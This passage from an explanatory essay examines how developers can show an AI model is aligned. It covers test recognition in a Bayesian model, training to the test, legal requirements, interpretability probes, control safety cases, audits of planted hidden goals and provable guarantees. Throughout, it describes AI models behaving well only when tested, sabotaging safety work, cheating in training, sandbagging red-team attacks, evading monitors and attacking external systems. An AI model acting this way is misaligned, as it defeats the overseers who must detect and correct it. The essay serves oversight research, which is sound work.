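| 99.9% | 97% | 1.03 | 9.7% |

If the model recognises 99% of the 3,000 tests, only about 30 of them provide any evidence. Making tests more realistic can strengthen the evidence far more than adding tests. A developer with 300 tests, half of which the model recognised, would get a factor of about 4.5.

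The zero-failure formula fails here for the same reason. After 3,000 tests without misconduct, it gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the misconduct rate, but this model would misbehave 1% of the time in real use, where there are no tests to detect.

The calculation does not imply that misalignment is likely, since the 10% was only a starting point. It also leaves out three complications. An aligned model that failed one test in 10,000 by honest error would have the same 74% chance of a clean record, so a clean record would not help distinguish it from the misaligned model. Tests often share a style, so a model that recognises one may recognise them all. However, a misaligned model that could not tell tests from real work might behave well in both to avoid being caught.

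Real evaluators face the same problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed instances of four frontier models sabotaging safety research when they worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. This is useful evidence of how the models behaved in those tests, but how strongly it counts against a hidden tendency to sabotage depends on how many of the tests a model with that tendency would have recognised as tests.

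### Training for the test

Even a model that never recognises a test may have learned good conduct only for situations like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in one test improved their scores on that test but not their results in separate audits.

Other training generalised much further. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

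SMIRK's developers kept their test images out of training, which was enough to support a claim about more images of the same kind. A developer claiming that a model is aligned could keep every test question out of training and still train on thousands of close variations. A low misconduct rate would then be accurate for that test but weak evidence of how the model behaves in new situations. To support a broader claim, the developer would have to disclose what kinds of cases it trained on and report results from tests that differ from them in more than wording.

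There is some evidence that bad conduct carries over too. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to develop more serious misalignment. A high cheating rate may therefore be a sign of more serious problems. A low rate does not rule them out, because a developer can train away the cheating that a particular test detects without removing its cause.

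### Do the laws ask for proof that a model has no hidden goal?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify what AI laws now require. A model that hides a property during tests produces the same record as a model that never had it, so no number of passed tests can show that the property is absent. This is the extreme case of the Bayes calculation, in which a misaligned model recognises every test and the factor is exactly 1. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on demographic bias, and do not accuse developers of fraud. A safety claim may be true and still be what they call "fragile", meaning that an independent party cannot reproduce the check or that the evidence does not support the conclusion.

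The paper's argument about evidence is sound for a model that can recognise tests perfectly, and still mostly right for one that is very good at it. Its account of the law is much less convincing. The paper lists the absence of hidden objectives among the properties for which governance instruments increasingly require evidence, and uses Article 55 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as leading examples. Both laws deal with how developers assess and manage risk, and neither requires a developer to show that its model has no hidden goal.

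For each instrument, Seth and Sankarapu record what the text explicitly requires and then infer an "implicit technical assumption", meaning what would have to be true of the model for the requirement to make sense. They bring hidden objectives into their analysis of SB 53 only after making this inference. They checked four of their 21 instruments against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also acknowledge that the gap may be partly deliberate, because regulators in other fields often ask for a documented process when nobody can verify the outcome.

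Another of the paper's examples is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. For the CV-screening tool, that means a recruiter should understand what a score of 70 does and does not indicate. The article does not require anyone to find out what the tool's network is computing.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a demonstration of alignment, because signatories must at least consider misalignment. Seth and Sankarapu's implicit assumption starts to matter in practice once a signatory can no longer argue that its model can't escape control. Some of the states suing OpenAI want a court to require such a demonstration outright, but no court has ordered one.

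For now, the developers that most need evidence about hidden goals are those that choose to make claims about such goals in an advertisement or a risk report.

### Evidence from inside the model

If behaviour cannot settle the question, the model's internal computations might. *Interpretability* research tries to work out what those computations represent. Seth and Sankarapu propose that outside evaluators who already get access to models before release should also receive three kinds of internal evidence:

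- A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside the network as its input and estimates whether a particular concept, such as deception, is present.
- *Activation patching* replaces some of those numbers with ones from a different input, to find out which parts of the network cause a behaviour.
- A *before-and-after comparison* checks whether the relevant internal structure appeared during safety training.

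Under the proposal, a developer that claims its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons would submit its refusal rates and all three kinds of internal evidence. An outside verifier would try to reproduce these results with a fixed computing budget, on secure hardware that keeps the model's weights hidden, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. An independent body would set the minimum thresholds in advance. For example, the probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, meaning that it would score a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it at least 95% of the time.

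This design has several features that most of the rules covered so far lack, including a pass mark that the developer does not choose. The thresholds also have some basis in research. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

Even a 1% error rate is a problem when deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches perhaps 97 of them. It also flags about 10,000 honest ones. An investigator would have to examine roughly a hundred false alarms for each real case.

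Researchers train a deception probe on examples they know to be deceptive, and nobody has such examples for a hidden goal that arose by accident in a new model. The probe might also detect only the kind of lying in its training examples. If Mythos 5's internal state matched its statement that the maintainer was simulated, a deception probe would not have flagged the statement.

Internal evidence can mislead in other ways. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call *superposition*, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A probe can therefore detect a pattern that accompanies a behaviour without causing it. Developers could also train a model to produce the pattern the probe detects. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace one fragile kind of evidence with another. They respond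 by requiring all three kinds of evidence to agree, which makes a coincidence less likely but does not rule out a shared error.

The proposal also does not solve the problem that motivates it, because a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal" does not qualify. A qualifying claim must concern something a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, such as whether the model refuses a request. Seth and Sankarapu add that the full set of checks is not yet practical on the largest models, because running them on secure hardware adds prohibitive overhead. Probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

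The most encouraging result on detecting hidden goals is from a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a concealed objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but it does not show how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

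Researchers can also use internal evidence to improve behavioural tests. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising tests, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. If this method worked reliably, more tests would count in the Bayes calculation. But suppressing a pattern may also disturb other parts of the model, which could account for some of the extra misbehaviour.

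### Safety cases for alignment

A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) distinguishes several arguments that a developer of advanced AI could make. The developer could argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try even if it could. The developer might also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned enough trust. Only the argument that the model would not try is an alignment claim.

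Inability is the easiest of these to support with today's tests, and METR relied mainly on inability when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. For more capable models, many researchers favour *control*, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes a model that works inside an AI company and might leak confidential data. A red team makes the model attack while the company's monitors try to catch it. Because the red team orders the attack, the result does not depend on whether the model would have chosen to attack or believed it was in a test.

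Suppose the monitors catch 95% of these attempts, and the company would shut the model down after catching it once. A misaligned model would then have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. That risk might be tolerable if success meant a leaked document, but not if it meant a catastrophe.

The developer must also show that the red team got the model's best effort, since a misaligned model could attack badly on purpose. Monitors can fail too. Järviniemi and colleagues relay Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Seth and Sankarapu object that control limits the risk without establishing anything about the model's goals. That may be an advantage for a regulator who mainly wants to prevent harm.

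A developer that wants to argue that its model would not try to cause harm needs to estimate how often a misaligned model would pass the same checks. It could do this by auditing models with planted goals, like the one in Anthropic's auditing experiment. Suppose auditors examine 20 such models, flag 17 of them, and never flag a model without a planted goal. A misaligned model would then have about a 15% chance of passing, and an aligned model would be almost 7 times as likely to pass. A clean audit would therefore lower a 10% probability of misalignment to 1.6%. This is much stronger evidence than passing 3,000 tests, most of which a misaligned model would recognise as tests.

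But with only 20 models, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 34%, which would reduce the factor to about 3. The planted goals may also be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers plant them with training methods they understand. An alignment safety case should list this possibility as a defeater, and no developer could yet fully answer it.

### Provable guarantees

Some researchers want stronger assurance than tests or arguments can give. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes building AI systems around three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof of safety, or at least a bound on the probability of harm.

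For example, an AI system might schedule the output of power stations. The world model contains the equations of the grid and the range of possible demand, and the specification states that no power line may carry more than its rated load. The AI proposes a schedule with a proof that the schedule satisfies the specification, and the operator accepts only schedules whose proofs the verifier has checked. The guarantee covers the schedule and not the AI's motives, so it holds whatever goals the AI has. This approach therefore removes the need to claim that the AI is aligned, but does not prove that it is.

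Such a system would be far easier to build now than in 2024, because language models can now write machine-checked proofs of real software. The main objections concern the other two components, the world model and the specification. If the specification left out hospitals, a misaligned AI could choose a schedule that protects every line but cuts off a hospital. Both components are much harder to provide for a general-purpose assistant, which would need a world model that predicts what people do with its advice and a definition of harm that covers medicine, politics and software.

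Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a world model may include uncertainty, and that society could restrict the most powerful systems to tasks that engineers know how to model. This restriction would be reasonable for running a power grid, but it would exclude most current uses of general-purpose models. If only one developer accepted it, that developer would lose customers to its competitors.

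Developers could also prove properties of the environment a model runs in. A proof that UK AISI's test network had no route to the internet would have protected the maintainer whatever Mythos 5's goals were. The proof would hold only if the mathematical model of the network was accurate and accounted for any flaws in the software that enforced the isolation. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July started in an environment that was supposed to be offline.
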